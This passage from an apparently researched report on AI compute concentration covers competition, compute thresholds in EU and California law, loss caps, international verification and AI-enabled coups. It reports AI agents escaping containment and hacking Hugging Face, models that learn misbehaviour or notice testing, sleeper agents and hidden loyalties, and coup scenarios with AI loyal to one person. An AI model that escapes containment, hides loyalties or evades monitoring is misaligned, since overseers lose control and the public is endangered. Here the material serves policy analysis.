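This kind of efficiency protects users from the shortage but does much less for anyone renting chips to train a new model. A startup or university would still pay the higher rent and might have to wait for chips behind customers with long contracts.

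Low prices can also keep new developers out. Korinek and Vipra reported that in late 2024 many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. At such prices, a newcomer would need investors willing to fund its research and training for years.

The leaders' revenue has grown greatly since then, but it may still not cover all their costs. The Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) cites Menlo's figures for annual rates of business spending on AI ($176.8 billion) and spending on model development ($102.5 billion). Menlo's claim that each dollar of development brings in $1.70 comes from these figures. But only $122.7 billion of the revenue goes to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If those three paid for all the development, they would have just $20 billion left to run their models for business customers. Customers therefore pay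 for much of the next model, but probably not all of it.

Some developers may already be able to resist pressure to lower prices. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought. OpenAI has responded by being more flexible, so customers still have some bargaining power.

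The median company in Kharazian's data spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median company in the top 1% of spenders spends $10,200, about 600 times as much. That top 1% provides 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from these businesses. Most of the heaviest spenders are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. They may have more use for AI, so the gap doesn't prove that cost keeps the others out. But if general AI did valuable work in every industry, companies that could afford only a little of it would be at a serious disadvantage.

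### How many developers can keep up?

When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. The top four developers were so close that users would prefer the first's answer to the fourth's only 58% of the time.

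This is strong evidence against a quick monopoly. However, most of the 16 had caught up with a 20-month-old model, and OpenAI had improved its models in the meantime. By the end of 2025, just four developers had made the ten highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, managed it remarkably fast. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model reached the top three. To Korinek and Vipra, this shows that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. Few people have that much money, but a monopolist that raised its prices too far would still have to worry about those who do.

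Other companies gave up competing alone. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think these startups had realised that the cost of competing was growing too quickly. Such deals can remove a competitor without a formal merger, which makes them harder for competition authorities to stop.

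### Can free models keep the market open?

Open-weight models weaken the natural monopoly argument because their users don't have to pay for training, and cloud companies can compete to offer the models at the lowest price. 岳 reports that open models cost US businesses an average of $0.13 per million tokens in 2026, compared with about $0.70 for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

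Between September 2025 and September 2026, open models' share of the tokens that US businesses used rose from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% because their average price dropped by about two-thirds. Closed models still handled 81% of the tokens at more than five times the price, so customers must think they are worth paying extra for. Better capability is probably the main reason, though support, security and habit may also matter.

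Chinese models receive 89% of the money that US businesses spend on open models. Moonshot's Kimi models receive 61%, followed by DeepSeek's with 15%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, receives 7%. American customers therefore have a cheap alternative to the leading closed models largely because Chinese developers keep publishing their models, and they could stop.

Some developers reduce the cost of catching up through distillation. They send a stronger model a large number of questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. This can be much cheaper than working out how to get those answers independently, because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the research.

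People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the company had distilled OpenAI's models, and AI Now Institute notes that many people believe this. Anthropic has similarly accused MiniMax, as described earlier. Even if both accusations are true, they don't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

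Distillation makes a lasting monopoly harder, since a leader that sells access to its model also gives imitators outputs to train on. But imitators need someone else to build a stronger model first. AI Now adds that improving the most capable models still takes enormous amounts of compute, so cheap copies don't remove the largest companies' advantage.

### Universities and public compute

Researchers outside AI companies can study small models and find new uses for large ones, but they often can't check what companies say about their most advanced systems. Marciniak cites two studies of unequal access to compute. In 2020, Ahmed and Wahed described a "de-democratisation" of AI research, and in 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues argued that this inequality threatens both academics' contributions and independent scrutiny.

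Academia was already far behind industry in compute before the recent boom in spending. In 2023, AI Now Institute's *What is “compute”, and why does it matter?* reported that the largest academic model had used only 1% as much compute as the largest industry model. Some new methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so researchers who can train only small models may also fail to see which ideas are important.

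Universities also lose researchers to companies, which pay more and offer better access to chips. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite. If too many researchers leave, universities will have fewer people to train the next generation.

Cloud companies sometimes give researchers free computing credits. The credits let researchers do work they couldn't otherwise afford, but Marciniak warns that they may steer researchers towards topics that suit the company's platform. A researcher who depends on a company for chips may also find it harder to criticise that company's models.

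Governments have tried to widen access by funding public compute. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give researchers access to computing and data, and in 2023 the British government planned to spend £100 million on compute. AI Now Institute put the cost of such national programmes at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $110 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the British budget in less than two days and $500 million in less than five. A $5 billion programme would match about six and a half weeks of the company's spending.

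Public programmes can still be useful without matching a leading developer. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% of the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would cost $1 million to $2 million at the rental prices used earlier. A government could pay for 250 to 500 such runs with $500 million. That would support a lot of independent research, although it wouldn't let a university build a competitor to Claude.

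The money might also end up with the same cloud companies. AI Now objected that the original NAIRR proposal would have amounted to one or a few contracts with them. Researchers would have got more compute, but the companies would have kept the same control over it.

### Models that outsiders can't buy

Customers can't buy access to a developer's best model if the developer keeps it to itself. As described earlier, Anthropic has tested unreleased models that score higher than any it sells. A developer might hold a model back because the model isn't safe enough to release, because the developer lacks the chips to serve customers, or because the model is more valuable for the developer's own research than as a product.

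Korinek and Vipra consider a developer whose internal models make its researchers faster. The developer would build its next model sooner, use that model to speed up its research again and move further ahead each time. This could eventually produce a monopoly even if competitors had plenty of money, provided that further progress didn't become too difficult. Keeping its models private would also prevent competitors from distilling them.

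The short leads on Epoch AI's index suggest that no company had pulled far ahead of its competitors by the end of 2025. But the index ranks released models, so a company's growing lead in unreleased models might not show up until much later.

Developers can also give some customers access before others. OpenAI let companies including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 early, which gave them an advantage over their competitors. In 2025 OpenAI's board had the contractual power to stop even Microsoft, a major investor, from using OpenAI's most advanced technology, and OpenAI officials had reportedly proposed doing so, according to the AI Now Institute.

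Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could make leading developers share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools. This would help competitors catch up, but it could also spread dangerous capabilities. A narrower rule could give independent researchers access for testing without requiring the developer to sell the model to everyone.

### What competition authorities have done

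Competition authorities began to examine these problems early. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The FTC's staff published a report a year later, which the AI Now Institute cites in describing how Microsoft could recover its investment in OpenAI through a share of OpenAI's revenue and through circular spending, in which a developer spends an investor's money on that investor's cloud services.

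Britain's Competition and Markets Authority identified three risks in 2024. Companies that control chips or data might restrict access to them, companies that already dominate other markets might use that power to distort competition in AI, and partnerships might extend the largest companies' dominance. In July 2024 the American, British and European authorities raised similar concerns in a joint statement. The European Union was also examining Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and the US Department of Justice was investigating Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a startup whose software helps companies use their chips more efficiently.

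These inquiries and statements didn't themselves change who controlled the compute. Authorities have a difficult choice, because the partnerships they worry about also gave OpenAI and Anthropic the chips to compete with Google. Mergers between suppliers and developers can also lower prices, because customers pay two profit margins when a chip owner and a model developer each add one, whereas a combined company might charge only one.

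Korinek and Vipra therefore discuss rules that would leave the companies intact but limit how they use their power. A cloud company might have to offer similar customers the same terms, or keep a developer's data away from its own AI teams. Authorities could also get stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance, since a buyer would keep what it had learned even if the two companies were later separated.

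Similar rules could protect companies that build products on top of AI models. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that whoever controls the infrastructure will determine whether entrepreneurs or a few large companies make those products. For example, a developer that sells both a model and a coding tool could give its own tool better access to the model than competing tools get.

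### Would a crash help the largest companies?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, thinks the market is already too concentrated. He warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). That figure looks somewhat high if he meant Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose combined share is below 60% by Epoch AI's ownership estimates.

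Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a fall in AI investment could let these companies absorb their competitors, as happened with American railways. The railways consolidated after a financial panic in 1873, and by the start of the twentieth century seven groups of financiers held about two-thirds of the network, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

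AI companies could follow the same path. Smaller cloud companies that have borrowed heavily might be unable to repay their debts if customers cancelled or lenders withdrew. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have other profitable businesses, could then buy the chips and data centres cheaply. CoreWeave looked vulnerable when it went public in 2025, because it had large debts and depended on Microsoft for much of its revenue.

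A crash could also help newcomers. After the internet boom of the late 1990s, much of the infrastructure stayed useful even though investors had paid too much for it. If the owners of unwanted AI chips had to rent them out cheaply, startups and universities could afford far more compute than they can now. Open-weight models would remain available even if the companies that made them failed.

The outcome would depend largely on who bought the failed companies' data centres and whether the buyers rented them to competitors. Wheeler wants regulators to act before a crash, because once the largest companies have bought their weaker rivals, it will be much harder to create new competitors.

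## Does concentrated compute make AI easier to oversee?

Concentrated compute makes it easier for a government to find the organisations that could build general AI, and to cut off one that breaks the rules. It helps much less in judging what those organisations have built. Laws in Europe and the United States use training compute as a test for which models need scrutiny, but in 2026 Anthropic trained some of the world's most capable models with less compute than the American threshold.

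### Why regulate chips?

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues made the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They point to four properties of compute that data and algorithms mostly lack. Each makes some kind of rule easier to enforce:

| Property | Why compute has it | What it lets a government do |
|---|---|---|
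| Detectable | Large data centres need huge buildings and a lot of power | Require developers to report large clusters and training runs, and check the reports against outside evidence |
| Excludable | The owner of a chip can refuse to let others use it | Allow only licensed developers to use large amounts of compute |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count chips and calculate how much work they could have done | Agree on a limit with other countries and verify that they keep to it |
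| Made by few suppliers | A handful of companies design and make the best chips | Have sellers and cloud companies check who their customers are |

Customer checks would resemble the ones banks make to prevent money laundering. A cloud company would identify anyone who wanted to rent a very large number of chips, report them to the government and refuse those without a licence. Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, so rules for those five would cover most of it. The companies could also help enforce penalties, since a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes.

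Outside detection has limits, though. In the satellite study of Huawei's Horinger site, the highest estimate of the site's compute was four times the lowest, and no image could show what the chips were calculating. Large developers are even harder to monitor from outside, because a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a small part of their yearly computing. To learn about individual runs, a government needs company records or access to the chips.

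Sastry and colleagues also warn that governing compute could invade people's privacy and give too much power to whoever runs the system. They recommend leaving small amounts of computing unregulated, which is safe only as long as dangerous models need large amounts.

### What the thresholds trigger

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets one at 10²⁶ FLOP, and so does New York's RAISE Act, according to 机器之心.

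| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| When a model crosses it | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | No separate notice |
| Testing and disclosure | Test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any large-scale risks | Publish a report on the model before releasing it |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
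| Extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | None | Publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The European rules are more flexible than California's. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the compute threshold if it judges the model capable enough, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose large-scale risks. California legislators would have to pass a new law to change the state's threshold.

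*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check. Future lawmakers can then use what the state learns. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

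### Thresholds as a first filter

A model's training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept this but defend thresholds as a first filter. They think regulators should use a threshold to choose which models to examine, then base each developer's obligations on tests of its model. They also think regulators should update the thresholds and use them alongside other measures.

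Regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine. Its main advantage is that a developer can calculate the FLOP before training starts, but can't know a model's test scores until the model exists. Outsiders with access to the records can also check the calculation, and more capable models have generally used more compute. Catching a harmless model wastes some of the developer's money on tests and paperwork, but missing a dangerous one is more serious because regulators may never examine it.

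A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. If set at one-tenth of that run's compute, it would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. The current record is Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

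But better methods are a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as estimated earlier, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take only 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A regulator who raises the threshold to keep the workload manageable will miss dangerous capabilities sooner, but lowering it means examining many ordinary models to find the few that matter. A threshold that moves with the frontier suits rules for the leading developers, while rules about a particular danger, such as help with making weapons, need a threshold that falls over time.

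### Frontier models below the American line

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP showed how quickly a threshold can go out of date. According to IT之家, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that rules should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

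Despite the disclosure, SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. The law's general duties apply to any company that has trained at least one model above the 10²⁶ threshold, and the largest Claude models may well have crossed it. But the duty to publish a report before release applies to each model separately, so a Claude model below the threshold would be exempt. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but a less careful developer with equally efficient methods could keep every model below the threshold and have no duties under this law. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers most frontier models.

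McCandlish cites an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, as an example of what the threshold misses. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published in the newspaper Mission Local, reported that OpenAI agents had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the hack as inadvertent and autonomous. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

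McCandlish blames the reliance on a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may matter just as much. The law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. A hack that hurt nobody could therefore go unreported, however much compute went into training the model.

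The law's history supports this reading. State senator Scott Wiener first proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener thinks it was a mistake to choose a narrower law. But the vetoed bill also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so if it would have covered the hack, it would have done so because of its broader duties, not a lower threshold.

Members of Congress responded to the hack by proposing a different kind of rule. Their bipartisan bill, introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". This power depends on what a system can do, so officials would need a reliable way to assess that.

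### Would a lower line protect the largest companies?

Anthropic supported SB 53's threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. It has also written a draft federal bill, which Politico obtained. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, since the government would use compute to select models and likely harm to decide what to do about them.

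David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thinks some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. In late November he added that the costs of a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold could favor rich laboratories over smaller ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

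The arithmetic supports part of his case. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $10 million to $21 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. If complying with the law cost $2 million per model (an invented figure), it would add 10–20% to the startup's training bill, while Anthropic spends $2 million on compute in about half an hour. Kumar and Manning's forecast also suggests that the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow quickly.

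Another part of Sacks's case looks weaker since Anthropic's disclosure. He said the proposed line of 10²⁵ FLOP was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models. Four days later, Anthropic revealed that several of its leading models had taken less than a tenth of that amount. The line is therefore at most about ten times below what those models used, which leaves little room for training methods to improve before similar models fall below it.

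McCandlish responds to the charge of self-interest by saying that a lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic probably does have more models in that range, but a lower threshold could still give it an advantage, because a company with a large safety staff can absorb the extra work more easily than a new competitor.

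Critics also see self-interest in Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which compete with its own closed ones. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting such models. OpenAI and Google signed it after some delay, but Anthropic did not. Masnick (2026), of the technology site Techdirt, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while seeking to ban everything that makes them good.

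A company-size test would address much of Sacks's objection. If the lower threshold applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, as SB 53's heaviest duties do, most startups would be exempt. But a small company could then build a dangerous model without the same scrutiny. That was unlikely when such a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but it becomes more likely every year.

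### What a training total leaves out

SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards its compute threshold, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting its training into stages. But the threshold counts every FLOP equally, and a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. Three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5.

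Counting only training compute misses gains made after training, because a reasoning model can become more capable when someone lets it run longer. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that governments may have to monitor how people run models if long reasoning makes the models dangerous. He says this could still be practical if the reasoning takes so much compute that only large clusters can supply it. In that case, concentrated compute would help governments monitor dangerous uses as well as training.

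The total leaves out experiments and distillation as well, so two models with equal totals can have very different amounts of work behind them.

A government could instead count all the compute a developer uses in a year. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100e can do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP annually, while a startup with 1,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁵. These differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so a threshold between them would be easy to apply even with rough estimates. Outsiders can also see whole fleets much more easily than single runs. But the threshold would miss a small group that had obtained an efficient method.

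### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on common limits based on measurements of the model itself, including its pretraining loss. A lower loss means a better model, so a limit on loss would be a minimum. No developer would go past a limit until researchers had met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss has several advantages for this purpose. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't quickly hit a limit, as ordinary benchmarks do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it can give warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested. It also falls when methods improve, even if compute stays the same, so it captures progress that a FLOP threshold misses.

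Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it can rank models in the wrong order. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

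A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks developers could make their models' loss look worse at almost no cost. Customers don't pay for low loss, and a developer can change its training to raise the loss without weakening the finished product. Making a model score badly on a broad index of abilities would be harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

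Kaplan's remaining worry is that a cap would push developers towards heavy reinforcement learning on smaller models. This kind of training can teach bad behaviour if even one of the thousands of practice tasks rewards the wrong thing. Anthropic ran automated audits on four models from the same round of later training, and the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice that it was being tested. He also acknowledges that stronger pretraining can make models harder to monitor, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

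Ivanov's 52% estimate, described earlier, is a rough guide to how much progress would continue under a cap. At a fixed loss, open-weight models gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The real effect might be smaller, because a cap would give developers a strong reason to work harder on later training.

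In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a cap despite these problems. They suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data to check for manipulation. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better methods that the cap stopped them from using. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the unused methods, progress could quickly return to almost where it would have been without the cap. So they would also limit research on pretraining methods. They think the time gained would probably be worth having even without that limit, and that developers could fix a flawed standard later.

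Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research the models do themselves. This combination would describe danger better than any single number, but regulators would depend far more on the companies for the data. Outsiders can estimate the size of a fleet of chips from power and sales records, while only the developer has the loss and internal test results. Replacing compute thresholds altogether would give up the independent evidence that made compute attractive to regulators.

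### Verifying an international agreement

A country that slows its own AI development will worry that its rivals won't. Barnett describes an agreement meant to solve this problem. Countries would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory and let one another verify the results. People could keep using existing models, so countries would give up much less by joining.

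Barnett wants governments to keep the chip supply chain concentrated and to encourage small users to rent chips from large cloud companies instead of buying them. He also proposes chips that must confirm their location to work. The concentrated supply chain is the strongest part of this plan, because inspectors could track new chips far more easily than chips already sold. All three measures make oversight easier by leaving more control with a few companies.

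Monitoring methods are less developed. Inspectors would need to tell training from ordinary use without seeing everything a company does, and today's tools for this are mostly prototypes. If countries didn't trust the tools, they might have to open their computing records completely or switch chips off while rivals watched. Military sites would be especially sensitive. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, so deep distrust doesn't rule out verification.

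Algorithmic progress would weaken such an agreement even if nobody cheated. Barnett cites estimates that compute requirements fall between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. He concludes that governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and harder to verify, because researchers can work almost anywhere.

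The 10²⁶ disclosure has already made some supporters of compute verification more pessimistic. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN discusses Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause couldn't last as long as the proposal assumes. Vladimir Nesov replied that that depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that a model like Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the new methods of 2026.

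Barnett thinks governments must act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to watch even the small clusters that could run it.

If Steven Byrnes's estimate is right and a gaming PC could run a human-level AI, governments would have to monitor millions of home computers. No free country could do that, and perhaps no country could. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could probably also reach expert level without crossing existing training compute thresholds. An RTX 4090 running at peak speed for a billion seconds, about the length of Cotra's human lifetime anchor, does roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold and less than a thousandth of California's.

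This would not happen all at once, because the first general AI would probably need far more compute than later ones. Governments could monitor general AI while it still needed that much compute. Afterwards they could still punish harmful uses and protect likely targets, but they could no longer rely on controlling chips.

### Can the companies resist their overseers?

A regulator that oversees only five companies can know each of them well. But those companies have more money and expertise than the regulator, and each has a lot to lose from strict rules. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as their wealth and political influence grow. He adds that their leaders tend to believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI and could use their systems to influence public opinion. He cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that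 attacked its critics. Even so, he considers company influence reversible, unlike algorithmic progress, which he thinks is almost impossible to undo.

Governments also compete with the companies for a small pool of experts. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one author joined Anthropic, one adviser joined OpenAI, and another author joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves show how few people are qualified to write, enforce and comply with these rules, though they are not evidence that anyone's advice was biased.

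The companies don't always want the same thing, which gives lawmakers some freedom and makes officials harder to mislead if they hear from more than one side. Anthropic asked for a lower threshold, and Nvidia campaigned against limits on open models. OpenAI and Anthropic have published data about their models that competitors could use, and they disagree in public about which measure should set the limits.

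However, many of the current commitments are voluntary. In September 2026 leading developers agreed to the White House Accord. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in his response to the loss proposal, quoted by Mowshowitz, that they would "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". By his description, the companies promised to develop standards, which is weaker than promising to meet standards that someone else has set. The accord could still matter if it leads to specific limits that outsiders can check.

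Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone somewhat further by committing to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's and test models before release. This addresses the main weakness of compute monitoring, because evaluators can examine a model that no satellite or power meter could reveal. Anthropic has also said it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. But these commitments are voluntary, so a company can withdraw from them when a competitor pulls ahead, which is when oversight matters most.

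A law could make the access permanent. SB 53 already makes the largest developers report on risks from models they use internally, and lawmakers could also require them to report each model's compute, loss and test results. The government would have leverage to enforce this, because a developer that refused would still need power, new chips and, in many cases, rented data center space.

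## Could control of the largest share of compute become control of a state?

Control of the largest share of compute could help a small group take over a state if AI became able to replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation every ruler needs, but compute alone would not be enough. In one recent estimate, most of this danger comes from heads of government, who already command an army, and less from company leaders, who would first have to get past the government.

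### Why rulers have always needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, which limits what the dictator can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this limit. It considers AI that is better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, and that can also control robots. Such AI would be far more capable than general AI, which only has to match experts at most intellectual work.

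Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some took very few people. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. So few plotters can succeed if the rest of the army doesn't resist. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If an army were made of robots, their makers would decide whether the robots obeyed those institutions or someone else.

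### Three risk factors and the compute behind each

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make coups easier. One is that leaders could openly have AI systems made loyal to them. For example, a president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the army might deploy them hastily during a crisis. If the developers had trained the robots to obey both the law and the president without deciding which comes first, the robots might follow an illegal order.

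A president who wanted AI to do the jobs of two million civil servants would need enough compute to run it. At the earlier central estimate, in which 1.7 million H100e do the work of 25 million people, that is about 136,000 H100e, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has. If each worker needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, it would take 2.8 million H100e, almost twice Colossus 2. Even that is a small part of the world's chips, so the president wouldn't need the largest share. The president would need chips that nobody else could switch off, because renting them would mean depending on the cloud company as much as on the civil servants the AI had replaced.

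AI could also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive might have a company's AI researchers secretly train the next model to serve the executive, and then have that model do the same to its successors. Years later, an army might buy robots designed by one of those models without knowing whom they served. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Davidson and colleagues say that such deception is still basic and easy to discover.

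A model's developer could give it hidden loyalties, something a cloud company that only rents out chips could not do. Adding these loyalties would probably take little compute, but a large share of compute could help the developer build a model so much better than the others that the army had to buy it. Auditors with weaker AI might then be unable to find the hidden loyalties.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Developers already use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Executives might restrict dangerous abilities to a few people, including themselves. They could also give their own projects more compute, which can make the same model more capable. When OpenAI's o1 used more compute to work on its answers, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80%.

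Newer models may gain even more from extra compute. James Tillman explains in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter (November 2026) that early reasoning models probably stopped improving once they used more compute on a task than they had in training. Some recent models keep improving well beyond that point, at least in fields such as mathematics and hacking where it is easy to recognise partial progress. Tillman thinks it could become worthwhile to spend 10²⁴ FLOP on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI. At the speeds used earlier for running models:

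- 1.7 million H100e would take about 41 minutes
- 1,000 H100e would take about seven weeks

Two groups with identical models could therefore have very different abilities. This is the most direct way a larger share of compute could give a group more power, and publishing the model would not remove the difference.

The three risk factors also reinforce one another. In one of the report's scenarios, the head of a US government AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including the drones and tanks the army eventually deploys. When the president tries to escalate a conflict, these machines surround the White House.

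### When a few months' lead becomes a large one

The leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of one another for about two years, so none has had exclusive access to the most powerful AI for long. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that this could change suddenly. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, a company with a lead of a few months could make years of ordinary progress in that time.

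Davidson gives a 40% chance that in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. On the capability scale from Ho and colleagues, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, so a four-month lead is normally about 0.18 units. Three years of progress at that rate is about 1.65 units, more than one and a half times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

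Cotra describes two ways in which the leader could use such a gap. It could sell its AI to the police and the army, which would then have to trust that the AI obeyed them and not the company. Or it could keep the AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Both depend on several assumptions:

| The argument assumes that | It fails if |
|---|---|
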